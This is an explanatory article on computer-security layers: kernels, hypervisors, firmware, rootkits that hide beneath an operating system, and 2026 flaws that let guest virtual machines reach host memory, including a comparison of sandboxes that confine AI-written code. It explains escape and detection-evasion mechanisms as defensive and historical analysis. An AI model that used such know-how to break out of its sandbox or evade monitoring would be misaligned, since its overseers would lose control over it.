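# Lower-layer defenses in computer security and how attackers got beneath them

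## What does it mean for one layer of a computer to lie beneath another?

Lower-layer defenses are security mechanisms that sit beneath the software they restrict. Each layer of a computer provides memory, processor time or devices to the layer above. A web browser depends on an operating system, which depends on the processor and on software stored in the machine's chips. A rented cloud server usually has another layer between the operating system and the hardware. Whoever controls a lower layer can normally read or change what the layers above it hold, but a higher layer should not be able to do this to the layers below. For about fifty years, designers have therefore moved their most important checks downward, and attackers have looked for ways to reach the same depth or go deeper. Advanced AI systems now run on the same kinds of machine, so the results matter to anyone who wants to keep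 them under control.

### The layers in order

Programs, the software that people use directly, are the top layer. The kernel, the core of an operating system, lies beneath them and controls memory and devices for all programs. A program cannot operate the disk or the network card itself, so it makes a system call, a request that switches the processor to the kernel's code at a fixed entry point. The kernel does the work or rejects the request, then returns the processor to the program.

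The processor enforces this division through privilege levels. It runs at one level at a time, and that level determines which control registers (small stores in the processor that hold its settings) the running code can access. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), a guide to the processor designs found in most phones, describes four levels numbered 0 to 3. Level 3 has the most privilege and is the lowest layer, so the numbers increase from the top of the stack to the bottom.

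Apart from resets and debugging, the privilege level changes only when the processor takes an exception or returns from one. An exception is an event that interrupts the running code. Taking one can raise the privilege level or leave it the same, and returning can lower it or leave it the same. A system call is a deliberate exception, so a program reaches the kernel's level only by giving up control to the kernel's own code.

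A hypervisor is software that sits beneath operating systems and runs several of them as separate virtual machines. The software inside a virtual machine is called the guest, and the machine and software that run it are called the host. The privileged specification of RISC-V, an openly published processor design, includes one classic way to run a guest. The guest's kernel runs at the privilege level meant for ordinary programs, and each time it attempts a privileged operation, the processor transfers control to the hypervisor, which imitates the operation's effect.

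Firmware is software that is stored in a device's own chips and runs before or beneath the operating system. Almost all electronic devices contain some, according to a 2018 notice from the US standards institute NIST, *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* On a RISC-V processor, the most privileged level is machine mode, which is also the only level every RISC-V processor must have. The specification describes code running there as "usually inherently trusted", because it has low-level access to the whole machine.

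| Layer | Arm level | RISC-V mode | What it supplies to the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0 | User | (top of the stack) |
| Kernel | 1 | Supervisor | Memory, processor time, files, use of devices |
| Hypervisor | 2 | Supervisor, with an extension | Virtual machines |
| Firmware | 3 | Machine | Startup and services such as switching a processor core on or off |
| Hardware | none | none | Execution of instructions, storage of data |

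Secure enclaves are a deliberate exception to this order. An enclave is a region of computation that the processor is meant to protect even from the kernel and the hypervisor. In data centers, the enclave is now commonly a whole virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the processor encrypts the memory of each such machine with a separate temporary key. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs, but should be able to read only encrypted data.

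### One memory read, from program to chip

When a program reads a number from memory, it supplies a virtual address. Two programs can use the same virtual address and reach different data. The kernel has already built a page table for each program, which tells the processor what physical memory the program may use and how.

The table maps memory in blocks called pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. It matches each virtual page to a physical block of the same size, called a frame, and each byte keeps its position within the block. If the table matches the program's page 7 to frame 300, then byte 20 of that page is at physical address 300 × 4,096 + 20 = 1,228,820.

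A part of the processor called the memory management unit does the lookup. As the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains, the unit first looks in a small cache of recent translations. If the translation isn't there, the unit walks through the table itself, which in Linux has up to five levels, each pointing to the next. A single flat table would waste space, since most of a program's virtual addresses are unused. The final entry holds the frame number and permission bits, which record, for example, whether code may write to the page as well as read it. On Arm processors the unit applies one set of permissions to programs at level 0 and another to the more privileged levels.

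When there is no valid entry, or the permissions forbid the access, the unit raises a page fault and the processor switches to the kernel. Many faults are routine. For example, the kernel may have moved the page to disk to free memory, so it fetches the page and lets the program continue. If the program was not allowed to access the address, Linux sends the program a signal that usually terminates it.

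A virtual machine normally adds a second address translation. The guest kernel's "physical" addresses are themselves virtual, and the hypervisor's tables map them to real memory. The guest's kernel can write anything into its own page tables and still reach only the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to it.

If no cache in the processor has the data, the physical address goes to the memory controller, the circuit that operates the memory chips. *Pudding* (Zheng, Cardoso de Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. The controller sends a command that opens a row of memory cells. Each cell stores its bit as a small electric charge, and amplifiers detect the charges and hold the whole row in a buffer. A second command selects a column, and its data travels back to the controller. A third command closes the row.

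None of these commands carries the program's identity, its privilege level or the permission bits. The chip receives a row and a column and returns what is stored there. *Memory-Centric Computing* (Mutlu, Olgun and Yüksel, 2025) describes memory in present designs as an inactive component that only serves the processor's requests and cannot manage even itself. Permissions therefore have to be checked before a request reaches the chip. The page tables are stored in the same chips as the data they govern, and only the permissions written in those tables keep programs from changing them.

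### Where the picture is not a simple stack

The read above started in the main processor, but other components also use memory, and some are running before the main processor starts. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, a server usually starts its management controller first (or, on Intel machines, the Management Engine, which runs in a companion chip). That component configures the hardware before it lets the main processor start. Arm's numbering does not cover such a component.

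Disks, network cards and graphics processors can also reach memory, commonly through direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without involving the main processor. These accesses bypass the page-table walk described above, so many machines put a separate translation unit between devices and memory. System software has to configure that unit correctly too.

A modern graphics processor is almost a second computer. Gu and colleagues identified several small processors inside Nvidia's H100, a chip used for AI work, each running its own firmware. One verifies the signatures on firmware before another, which manages the chip's resources, starts that firmware. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's graphics processors, describes the graphics processor's own page tables, which sit in its memory. A field in each entry records whether the page is in that memory or in the main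 system's.

*Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) models a machine as a graph of connected components. The team, at ETH Zurich, wrote formal descriptions of eight hardware platforms from the manufacturers' manuals and used automated solvers to look for ways to break the intended protections. They found a previously unreported flaw in a server chip called ThunderX-1. A filter in front of the chip's memory should keep ordinary software out of regions reserved for more trusted software, but ordinary software could write to the registers that define those regions. The vendor, Marvell, confirmed the flaw, found that it also affected its current processors, and issued a fix for them.

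For security, one layer lies beneath another when it sets limits on how the other runs and the other cannot change those limits. The ThunderX-1 filter stood between the software and the memory, where a lower layer should be, but it was not beneath the software in this sense because the software could rewrite the filter's rules.

Software designers may be slow to recognize how tangled the hardware has become. Timothy Roscoe, who co-wrote Sockeye, complained in a 2021 keynote, *It's Time for Operating Systems to Rediscover Hardware*, that operating systems researchers still assumed a simplistic machine that "bears little resemblance to modern reality".

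### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard for judging any of these checks dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) considered the harder case of a legitimate user who writes programs to subvert the operating system. Teams that tried to break into the systems of the day had succeeded every time. Anderson added that a failed attempt would still have left the security of the system unknown.

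The study proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
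2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson then applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But a program had to call the operating system to read a file or print a result, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which broke the second condition. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to meet the third condition. Attackers had also broken in several times already, so the system failed the first.

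In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explained that any operating system with total privilege has to be correct in all its parts, because a flaw anywhere in it can give an attacker complete control. Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. Anderson proposed gathering the security functions into a small "security kernel", which could form the core of a new operating system or of "an operating system for running an operating system", that is, a hypervisor.

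The trusted computing base differs from one guarantee to the next. For the privacy of an ordinary program's data, it includes the kernel, any hypervisor, the firmware and the hardware. Enclave designers try to exclude the host's kernel and hypervisor, but other components may be added. In Nvidia's scheme for protecting work on graphics processors, Gu and colleagues count the protected virtual machine, including its operating system, as a critical part of the base because it has full power to configure the graphics processor.

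A guarantee also needs a threat model, a statement of the attackers and abilities a defense should withstand and those it excludes. Nvidia's scheme is meant to withstand an attacker who can control the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, tamper with traffic between the main and graphics processors, and even remove the graphics processor from the machine. It excludes denial of service, since whoever controls the host can always refuse to run the work. It also excludes elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. An attack by an excluded route can still expose a customer's data without contradicting the vendor's claim.

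### Reading, changing, and what the checks take for granted

Anderson distinguished three goals an attacker might have: acquiring information, modifying it, or denying users the system's services. The matching protections are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most attacks on lower layers concern confidentiality and integrity.

Integrity is the easier to state exactly. Fiedler and colleagues write it for ThunderX-1 as an equation. For every address *a* in the protected region, whatever the ordinary software does,

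memory_after[*a*] = memory_before[*a*].

For a machine to keep a secret confidential, everything an outsider can observe must be the same in any two possible runs that differ only in that secret. This can include how long an operation takes.

Confidentiality and integrity can fail separately, because an attacker may read data without altering it or corrupt data without reading it. But permissions are also data, so an attacker who can change a page-table entry, or a register that defines a protected region, may gain the right to read secret data. Confidentiality therefore depends on the integrity of the stored permissions.

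Careful proof can settle whether such records are safe on a chip that behaves as its manual describes. After finding the flaw in ThunderX-1, Fiedler and colleagues added the missing check to their model and showed how to prove by induction that the protection holds however long the machine runs, because it holds at the start and no possible step can break it. They warn that real hardware can deviate from its manual, and software written from an accurate reading of the manual may then be insecure.

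Each stage of the memory read depends on the layer beneath it working correctly. A correct page table restricts a program only if the processor applies it. The processor's check works only if the memory chip returns the bits that were last written there, without changing any others. Anderson stated this condition in 1972, writing that the model "assumes properly operating or fault tolerant hardware". The study added that experience with large shared computers suggested that hardware faults had little effect on security "except for a few isolated incidents".

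## Why did attackers and defenders both keep moving down?

*SubVirt* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2006) explained why both intruders and the people trying to detect them move to lower layers. The paper is about rootkits, which are sets of tools that intruders install to hide on a computer after breaking into it.

They argue that attackers and defenders both want control, meaning the ability to monitor, intercept and modify what other software does. Lower layers implement whatever the upper layers depend on, so a program's only view of memory is the one the operating system gives it. The side holding the lower layer therefore has a fundamental advantage. A security tool beneath the malware should be able to detect, contain and remove it, while malware beneath the security tool should be able to evade the tool and manipulate how it runs. If both run in the kernel, neither has a built-in advantage,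 and the side that better anticipates the other wins.

As King and colleagues read the history, early rootkits replaced ordinary system programs. For example, an intruder could replace the Unix command *ps*, which lists running programs, with a version that left some out. Defenders caught this with tools such as Tripwire, which computes checksums of files to detect changes. Rootkits then moved into the kernel. One called FU altered the kernel's own records of running programs, so even an unmodified listing tool produced a false list.

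Detectors followed rootkits into the kernel to check those records. Researchers then built Shadow Walker, which hid a rootkit's memory by interfering with page tables and page faults. King and colleagues expected the next detectors to inspect the code that handles page faults. A rootkit could not prevent this because it ran at the same privilege level as the detector.

### An operating system moved into a virtual machine

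To give attackers the advantage, the team built two prototype rootkits that ran beneath the kernel. Each installed a hypervisor under an existing operating system and ran that system as a guest from the next startup. One used Microsoft's Virtual PC to target Windows XP, and the other used VMware to target Linux. The malicious programs ran in a separate operating system that the guest could not reach.

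The attacker in this scenario already had administrator rights. On an ordinary PC in 2006, nothing ran between the kernel and the firmware, so the attacker could install a hypervisor there without having to defeat an existing one.

The team wrote four example services: a fake website for stealing passwords, a keystroke logger, a search through the guest's files for passwords and keys, and a countermeasure against Red Pill, a small program that detected virtual machines. The keystroke logger took only about 300 lines of new code. One of the researchers used an infected machine without realizing it. Startup was slower, though. Windows XP normally reached its login prompt in 23 seconds, but on an infected machine it took 54 seconds after a simulated reboot and 101 after the power had been off. King and colleagues conceded that rootkits of this kind were bulkier and harder to install than ordinary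 ones, so the extra control might not be worth the trouble for every attacker.

SubVirt favored defenses that ran beneath the rootkit. A detector could run on dedicated hardware, or the owner could start the machine from a trusted disc and examine the hard disk before the rootkit loaded. The paper advised unplugging the computer before starting from the disc, because its Linux prototype could fake a shutdown.

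Defenders could also install a hypervisor before an attacker did, and the team built one. It blocked changes to the boot software unless they carried a valid cryptographic signature, and it ran the checking code in a separate virtual machine, where malware in the guest could not reach it. A rootkit could still insert itself between this hypervisor and the operating system, but the defender would control the layer below it.

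### Disk blocks and files

A defender who moves down loses information. A guest works with files, network connections and named variables, while a hypervisor handles disk blocks, network packets and bytes of memory. Computer scientists call this difference the semantic gap.

Suppose a guest saves a 10,000-byte letter on a disk with blocks of 4,096 bytes. The hypervisor receives requests to write three numbered blocks, perhaps far apart, and a few more that hold the file's name and the list of its blocks. A request to write block 81,204 doesn't show that the block is the middle of a letter. A defender using the hypervisor to protect that one file must first work out which blocks make it up. This gap between blocks and files hinders attackers too. King and colleagues' keystroke logger could read each key press directly from the imitation keyboard, but their file search had to interpret the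 guest's data first.

One attempt to recover the meaning was VMwatcher, which Jiang, Wang and Xu presented in *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based “Out-of-the-Box” Semantic View Reconstruction* (2007). VMwatcher reads a guest's raw disk and memory from outside without changing them, and interprets the data using the guest operating system's own definitions. It uses file-system drivers to turn disk blocks into files and directories. To list the processes (running programs) in a Linux guest's memory, it starts at the known location of the first entry in the kernel's process list and follows the links from one entry to the next. Because programs use virtual addresses, VMwatcher also has to do in software the page-table walk the processor would normally do.

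This took half a second for a Linux guest. The locations of such structures in Windows are not always public, so VMwatcher had to search the whole memory for characteristic byte patterns, which took 10 seconds for 128 megabytes and 80 seconds for a gigabyte.

The team then tested more than ten Windows rootkits and a dozen for Linux, comparing what tools reported inside a guest with what they reported outside. This exposed hidden processes or files in every case. In one test, a Windows guest held the files of two rootkits, but only Hacker Defender was running. Inside the guest, Symantec's antivirus program found only the idle rootkit. From outside, the same version found both, and the difference showed which one was active.

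Those rootkits hid from tools inside the machine, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that malware could try to mislead an outside observer instead. Malware that controls the guest's kernel can run hidden processes from a private list and leave them off the standard list that VMwatcher reads. A check on the kernel's code would reveal that someone had altered it, though perhaps not what the alteration hid. Malware might also stay in memory, where a disk scanner would not find it.

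King and colleagues' argument needs a qualification. A hypervisor can read and change every bit in the guest, but the guest's kernel determines what those bits mean, and an attacker may control that kernel.

### Could a malicious hypervisor stay hidden?

SubVirt left traces, including a modified disk and a set of imitation devices. *Subverting Vista Kernel For Fun And Profit* (Rutkowska, 2006) presented Blue Pill, a design without these traces. Joanna Rutkowska, who had also written Red Pill, used virtualization instructions that AMD had just added to its processors to move a running Windows system into a virtual machine without a restart. Blue Pill wrote nothing to the disk and let the guest use the real devices, though by default it did not survive a reboot. Rutkowska wanted it to stay hidden even from people who knew exactly how it worked, a goal she compared to modern cryptography.

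Timing was Blue Pill's obvious weakness, because the processor hands certain instructions to the hypervisor and they take longer than they would without one. Rutkowska answered that the hypervisor could adjust the clock that the guest reads, though her slides listed this as future work. An outside stopwatch would still expose the delay, but she asked her audience to imagine using one on 1,000 company computers several times a day. She concluded that Blue Pill "should be undetectable in any practical way (when fully implemented)".

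In *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, including engineers from the hypervisor makers VMware and XenSource, argued that it was impossible to hide a hypervisor from its guest. They pointed out that the two have to share the processor, and they wrote a tool that measured how many entries the hypervisor took up in the processor's cache of address translations.

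A detector can work without a clock by running an operation that involves the hypervisor on one processor core and a trivial operation on another, then comparing how many of each finish. To hide every difference of this kind, the hypervisor would have to simulate the machine cycle by cycle, which slows it by a factor of about 25,000. Even then, the guest could reach outside clocks over any network connection. Garfinkel and colleagues did set aside hypervisors that tamper with the detector itself, because tampering works only against detectors the attacker already knows. King and colleagues had used this tactic against Red Pill.

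In *Don’t Tell Joanna, The Virtualized Rootkit Is Dead*, Ptacek, Goldsmith and Lawson (2007) described a hypervisor rootkit they had written for Intel processors in fewer than 1,000 lines of code. One instruction that normally took about 200 processor cycles took about 40,000 under a hypervisor. They agreed with Rutkowska that a rootkit could hide this delay by adjusting the clock, which they estimated would take about five lines of code. They therefore proposed an indirect test, in which the detector fills a cache, triggers the hypervisor, and checks whether its data is still there. Their slides give no success rates for the test. According to the blog post *Virtualization Rootkit Wars* (September 2007), US researchers challenged the Blue Pill team to a public detection contest, and the team responded with a list of conditions.

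The critics had the better case on whether software can detect a hypervisor, but detecting one doesn't show whether it is malicious. Garfinkel and colleagues argued that rootkits like Blue Pill make the defender's work easier, because detecting a hypervisor is simpler than finding out whether someone has subverted a kernel. That holds on a machine that should have no hypervisor, but they also expected virtualization to become ubiquitous, and customers expect a rented cloud server to run on a hypervisor.

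Prevention matters more at the hypervisor layer. Garfinkel and colleagues endorsed a version of King and colleagues' remedy, a minimal hypervisor that loads first and refuses to load any other hypervisor without a valid signature. They considered this complete protection, but it requires something at a still lower layer to load the minimal hypervisor first and unaltered.

### Where the descent stops

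Firmware starts the hypervisor and hardware runs the firmware, so each defense depends on the security of the layer below it. Attackers have written malware for firmware too. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, asked how far this reliance extends. His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for the processor.

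Thompson imagined a compiler that recognizes the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password while translating it. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong. The alteration would still be visible in the compiler's own source, so Thompson added a second one, which makes the compiler recognize its own source and insert both alterations whenever someone builds a new version. The attacker can then delete both from the source, and the altered compiler will still produce another altered compiler from the clean code.

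Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on software they did not write entirely themselves. He added that an attacker could make the same kind of alteration to other tools that process programs, or to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. The lower the level, he said, the harder the alteration would be to find. Ptacek and colleagues included his compiler among the landmarks in the history of rootkits.

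The login program's security depends on the compiler, even though the compiler does not sit beneath it as a kernel does and finished its work earlier, perhaps on another machine. The trusted computing base therefore includes the tools that built the system as well as the layers that run it, so a defender who controlled the lowest layer would still have to trust whoever made those tools.

In practice the descent stops at a component that someone decides to rely on without checking it further, which engineers call the root of trust. Jiang and colleagues openly chose the hypervisor for VMwatcher, assuming that malware could not break out of the guest and corrupt it. They argued that a hypervisor has much less code than an operating system, changes less often, and offers its guests only a limited interface. These are good reasons to expect fewer flaws in a hypervisor, but it could still have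 some.

### Moving security software back up

Code in a low layer can do great damage even without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its intrusion-detection product, which runs partly in the Windows kernel. More than 8 million machines crashed and failed to restart, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

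A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault in the kernel can stop the whole computer. Each security product that runs in the kernel therefore adds to the code that Anderson warned has to be correct.

Vendors had put their products in the kernel for much the same reasons that King and colleagues gave. A product there can detect that a program is about to start and block it before it does anything. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, told CIO Dive that software in user mode, the privilege level of ordinary programs, detected a new process only after it had started, which might be too late.

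Microsoft responded to the outage with a plan to let security products work from user mode. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors a private preview that July. The finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

According to Microsoft's *What's next*, which announced that release, Windows reports events involving files, processes, system settings and certain other objects to the security product, which runs in user mode and can block them. This appears to meet Yosifovich's objection for those events. Microsoft's code now does the filtering and enforcement that each vendor used to do in the kernel, while the vendor's code makes the decisions in user mode. If the vendor's code fails during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system.

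Tampering is harder to solve. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told CIO Dive before the release that a product in user mode runs at the same level as the malware it is meant to stop, so each has the same opportunity to disable the other. King and colleagues described the same stalemate one layer lower. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET said the industry was already hearing of ransomware tools built to disable security products.

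In early December 2026, the move out of the kernel has only begun. Microsoft lists the first products, from Bitdefender and Sophos, for the last quarter of 2026, and most of the others, including Falcon, for the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon's customers already have, which suggests Falcon will keep some code in the kernel. Anscombe expected a similar mixture across the industry, with some products running both inside and outside the kernel.

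## What do hypervisors protect, and how have guests reached the host?

Microsoft is moving other companies' security products out of the Windows kernel, and it also uses a hypervisor to restrict the kernel from below. Cloud companies use hypervisors to keep customers who share a server from reaching each other's data. In both cases, the hypervisor should confine a guest to its own memory, devices and processor time, even if an attacker fully controls the guest's kernel.

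### How a hypervisor confines a guest

The hypervisor specifies in advance which of the guest's privileged operations the processor should hand over to it. For example, if the guest tries to halt an idle processor core, the hypervisor can let another guest use the core.

Early PC processors made this difficult because they silently ignored some privileged operations when less privileged software attempted them, so a hypervisor could not intercept them. Hypervisors had to rewrite parts of the guest's code as it ran, until Intel and AMD added a separate processor mode for guests in 2005 and 2006.

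The hypervisor's page tables limit which memory the guest can reach. In the earlier example, a program's page 7 led to frame 300. Inside a virtual machine, the hypervisor's table might map the guest's frame 300 to real frame 9,120, which puts byte 20 of the page at address 9,120 × 4,096 + 20 = 37,355,540. If the guest tries to use a frame number that has no entry in the hypervisor's table, the access causes a fault.

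The second translation makes memory access slower. The guest's tables sit at guest addresses, so the processor has to translate the location of each table before reading it. If the guest's table has *n* levels and the hypervisor's has *m*, a full lookup can take *n*(*m* + 1) + *m* memory reads. With four levels in each, that is 24 reads, compared with 4 on a machine without a hypervisor. The processor caches recent translations, so it can skip most of these lookups.

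Guests usually work with imitation disks and network cards. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, runs in the host's kernel and leaves an ordinary host program, such as QEMU, to imitate most of the hardware (*seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases*, 2022). To save a file, the guest typically puts a request in memory it shares with this program, giving a block number, a length and the location of the data. The program then writes the data to the host's real storage.

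Imitating a device in software is slow, so a hypervisor may give a guest direct use of a real one, such as a graphics processor. The guest could tell that device to copy the host's memory through direct memory access. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and memory, prevents this by looking up every address the device uses in a table that the hypervisor controls. For example, the table might translate the guest's frame 300 to real frame 9,120. The device cannot reach frames that belong to the host or to other guests.

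### Using a hypervisor to restrict the Windows kernel

Microsoft applied these mechanisms to a single operating system in Windows 10, released in 2015. With virtualization-based security, a hypervisor divides one machine into two environments. The normal kernel and ordinary programs run in the first. A much smaller "secure kernel" runs in the second, in memory that the normal kernel cannot read or change.

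A feature called memory integrity uses this division to stop the normal kernel from running unapproved code. The hypervisor's page tables have their own permission bits, and the processor allows an access only if both these tables and the kernel's permit it. In the hypervisor's tables, no page of the normal kernel's memory is both writable and executable. Before the kernel can run a new driver, code in the secure environment has to check the driver's signature. The hypervisor makes the driver's pages executable only after this check, and the kernel can then no longer write to them.

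Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw that lets them write anywhere in the normal kernel's memory. Without memory integrity, they could write new instructions into a page, mark the page executable in the kernel's page table, and run them. Memory integrity prevents this because the processor also checks the hypervisor's table, which still forbids execution even if the attacker changes the kernel's table. The IOMMU has to protect the same memory, or the attacker could use a device to overwrite approved code.

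Another feature, Credential Guard, keeps certain login secrets in the secure environment. The normal kernel can request operations that use them but should not be able to copy them.

An attacker who controls the normal kernel can still change the kernel's data, because the kernel itself has to be able to change it. Altering a few bytes in the record of a running program can give that program an administrator's rights. The attacker can also read ordinary programs' memory, record passwords as people type them, and interfere with security products. They may also be able to run fragments of approved code in an unintended order, or load a driver that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Microsoft has added protection for some kernel data and a list of blocked drivers, but the semantic gap remains. The hypervisor can enforce a rule about which code may run, but it generally cannot determine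 whether the kernel should have made someone an administrator.

### Why guests can escape

Each service a hypervisor offers gives the guest a way to send data to the host. A malicious guest can send a disk request containing values that no normal operating system would send. If the host's code fails to check a length or a location, it may overwrite memory beyond what was reserved for the request.

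Firecracker, Amazon's compact alternative to QEMU, had a flaw of this type in its virtual device code. According to the Vulners vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-5747*, someone with administrator rights in a guest could crash the Firecracker process and might have been able to run code on the host. A guest can sometimes read the host's data even without such a software flaw. The VMScape attack does this by exploiting speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

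Optional features add code that a guest can reach. Nested virtualization, which lets a customer run a hypervisor inside a rented virtual machine, caused repeated trouble in 2026. A program in the inner machine needs three address translations, but the processor performs only two. KVM therefore merges the inner hypervisor's table with its own to make a "shadow" page table for the processor to use. KVM must update the shadow table when the guest changes the original, and keep lists of the shadow entries so that it can delete them later. The guest controls many of the changes that KVM has to track.

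### Januscape and the flaws that followed

In *Januscape* (2026), the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed an error in this record-keeping that let a guest corrupt the host kernel's memory. The Linux kernel project explained the cause in a public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026). KVM could reuse a tracking structure meant for one kind of mapping to track another kind. When KVM later deleted the mapping, it failed to find the matching list entry, so the entry stayed in place and pointed to memory that KVM had released. This kind of error, called a use-after-free, is dangerous because an attacker who can influence what next fills the released memory may be able to control what the kernel does.

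The attack required a host running KVM on an Intel or AMD processor, with nested virtualization available to the guest. The attacker also needed control of the guest's kernel, which cloud customers normally have on the machines they rent. In *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, a notice for Ubuntu Linux users, Arnold (2026) advised operators to turn off nested virtualization until they could install a fix. Cloud customers were not at risk if their provider did not offer nested virtualization.

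Januscape worked in kvmCTF, Google's contest for breaking out of KVM guests, before a fix existed. The code Kim released with the announcement only crashes the host.

*Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) dated the error to August 2010, so it remained for almost 16 years in source code that anyone could read. The fix added six lines and removed four, according to a patch notice from Cengiz Can (2026) of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu.

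An earlier fix had closed a similar hole in the same code but missed this one. Amazon engineers had also reported a use-after-free in KVM's shadow page tables by March 2026, according to *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (Roy, 2026). They found it by fuzzing, or feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

More flaws involving nested virtualization soon followed. In August, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that Kim had found another flaw in the shadow page tables, and that this one, called Zapscape, let a guest run commands on the host with full privileges. The next month, the site's *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) described a flaw on Arm processors.

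In November, researchers at the security firm Terra Security read about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from their own virtual machine at the cloud company DigitalOcean, The Hacker News reported in *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). When a virtual machine running inside another one stops, KVM should direct the processor back to the page table that confines the outer one. In one situation on AMD processors, KVM left the processor using a table in memory that the kernel had already released. Once the kernel reused that memory, the guest could fill it with its own entries, and the processor treated them as the hypervisor's.

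The researchers tested writing to the host kernel's memory only on their own server, where they changed 32 bytes. They traced the flaw to a 2022 patch for a different security problem in nested virtualization. Many of the cloud providers they surveyed were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD machines.

The Linux kernel's security team scored the November flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and counted denial of service as the only impact. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the demonstration at DigitalOcean. There are no reports of attackers using this flaw, though criminals and state-backed groups have used escapes from other hypervisors.

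### A missing check in the processor

Even a flawless hypervisor depends on the processor's microcode. In February 2026, AMD disclosed CVE-2025-52534, a missing bounds check in microcode that could let a malicious guest write to the host's memory (AMD, 2026). The flaw affected only "Turin Dense" chips, part of AMD's EPYC 9005 server line. AMD had found it internally and released fixes to computer manufacturers in June and July 2025.

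AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. This suggests that a guest had little control over what it wrote or where, but AMD's one-sentence description doesn't give outsiders enough detail to confirm that. Even a small write can be serious if an attacker can aim it at a page-table entry, though AMD did not say this was possible.

Some hardware flaws are harder to repair. The same bulletin listed a flaw in the connection between processors and devices that could let a guest disrupt the host. AMD offered a workaround in the startup settings for an older server line but planned no fix for a related line of embedded processors.

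### Is a hypervisor safer because it is smaller?

Anderson wanted a security mechanism small enough to analyze completely, and Jiang and colleagues trusted their hypervisor partly because it had less code than an operating system. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) reports about 8,400 lines of source code for the Arm version of Bao, 9,900 for that of Jailhouse and 67,000 for that of Xen. Linux has tens of millions of lines, although most of them belong to drivers that any one machine does not use.

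Xen has about eight times as many lines of code as Bao, but not necessarily eight times as many flaws, because some lines are riskier than others. Bao and Jailhouse are small partly because they do less. They give each guest a fixed share of the machine, which suits a car's control computer better than a cloud server whose customers come and go. Jailhouse also relies on about 2,200 lines in a Linux module and gives one of its guests special privileges, so more code has to be correct than its own line count suggests. A small codebase does make formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, more practical.

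Counts of published flaws are a poor test of the argument, because they also depend on how hard people have looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that confine code written by AI systems. One used libkrun, a lightweight program for running virtual machines. Libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but there was also no public fuzzing or published academic study of it, so they called the zero count "absence-of-signal, not safety".

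They also measured how much of the host's kernel each product could use. Firecracker's filter allowed it only 55 different system calls. An ordinary container, which isolates programs but runs them on the host's kernel, had no such filter in the default setup they tested.

The team then checked which of 14 kernel features linked to past attacks were reachable from inside each product. Firecracker left 7 reachable and the container left 11. Arrakis, which also uses virtual machines but gave its guests access to KVM's own interface, had the most, with 12. gVisor, which imitates a Linux kernel and isn't a hypervisor, had the fewest, with 5. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, but a product's defaults mattered as well as its type.

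A fair measure of size must include all the host code that handles a guest's data. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai disclosed PwnEscape, a Linux kernel flaw found during a security challenge run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker virtual machine. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Yibelo read host memory from Vercel's live service, about 32 bytes per network packet. On his own similar machines, he also crashed the host and took control of it. Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading customers' files or secrets. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning tool, and directed and checked the research.

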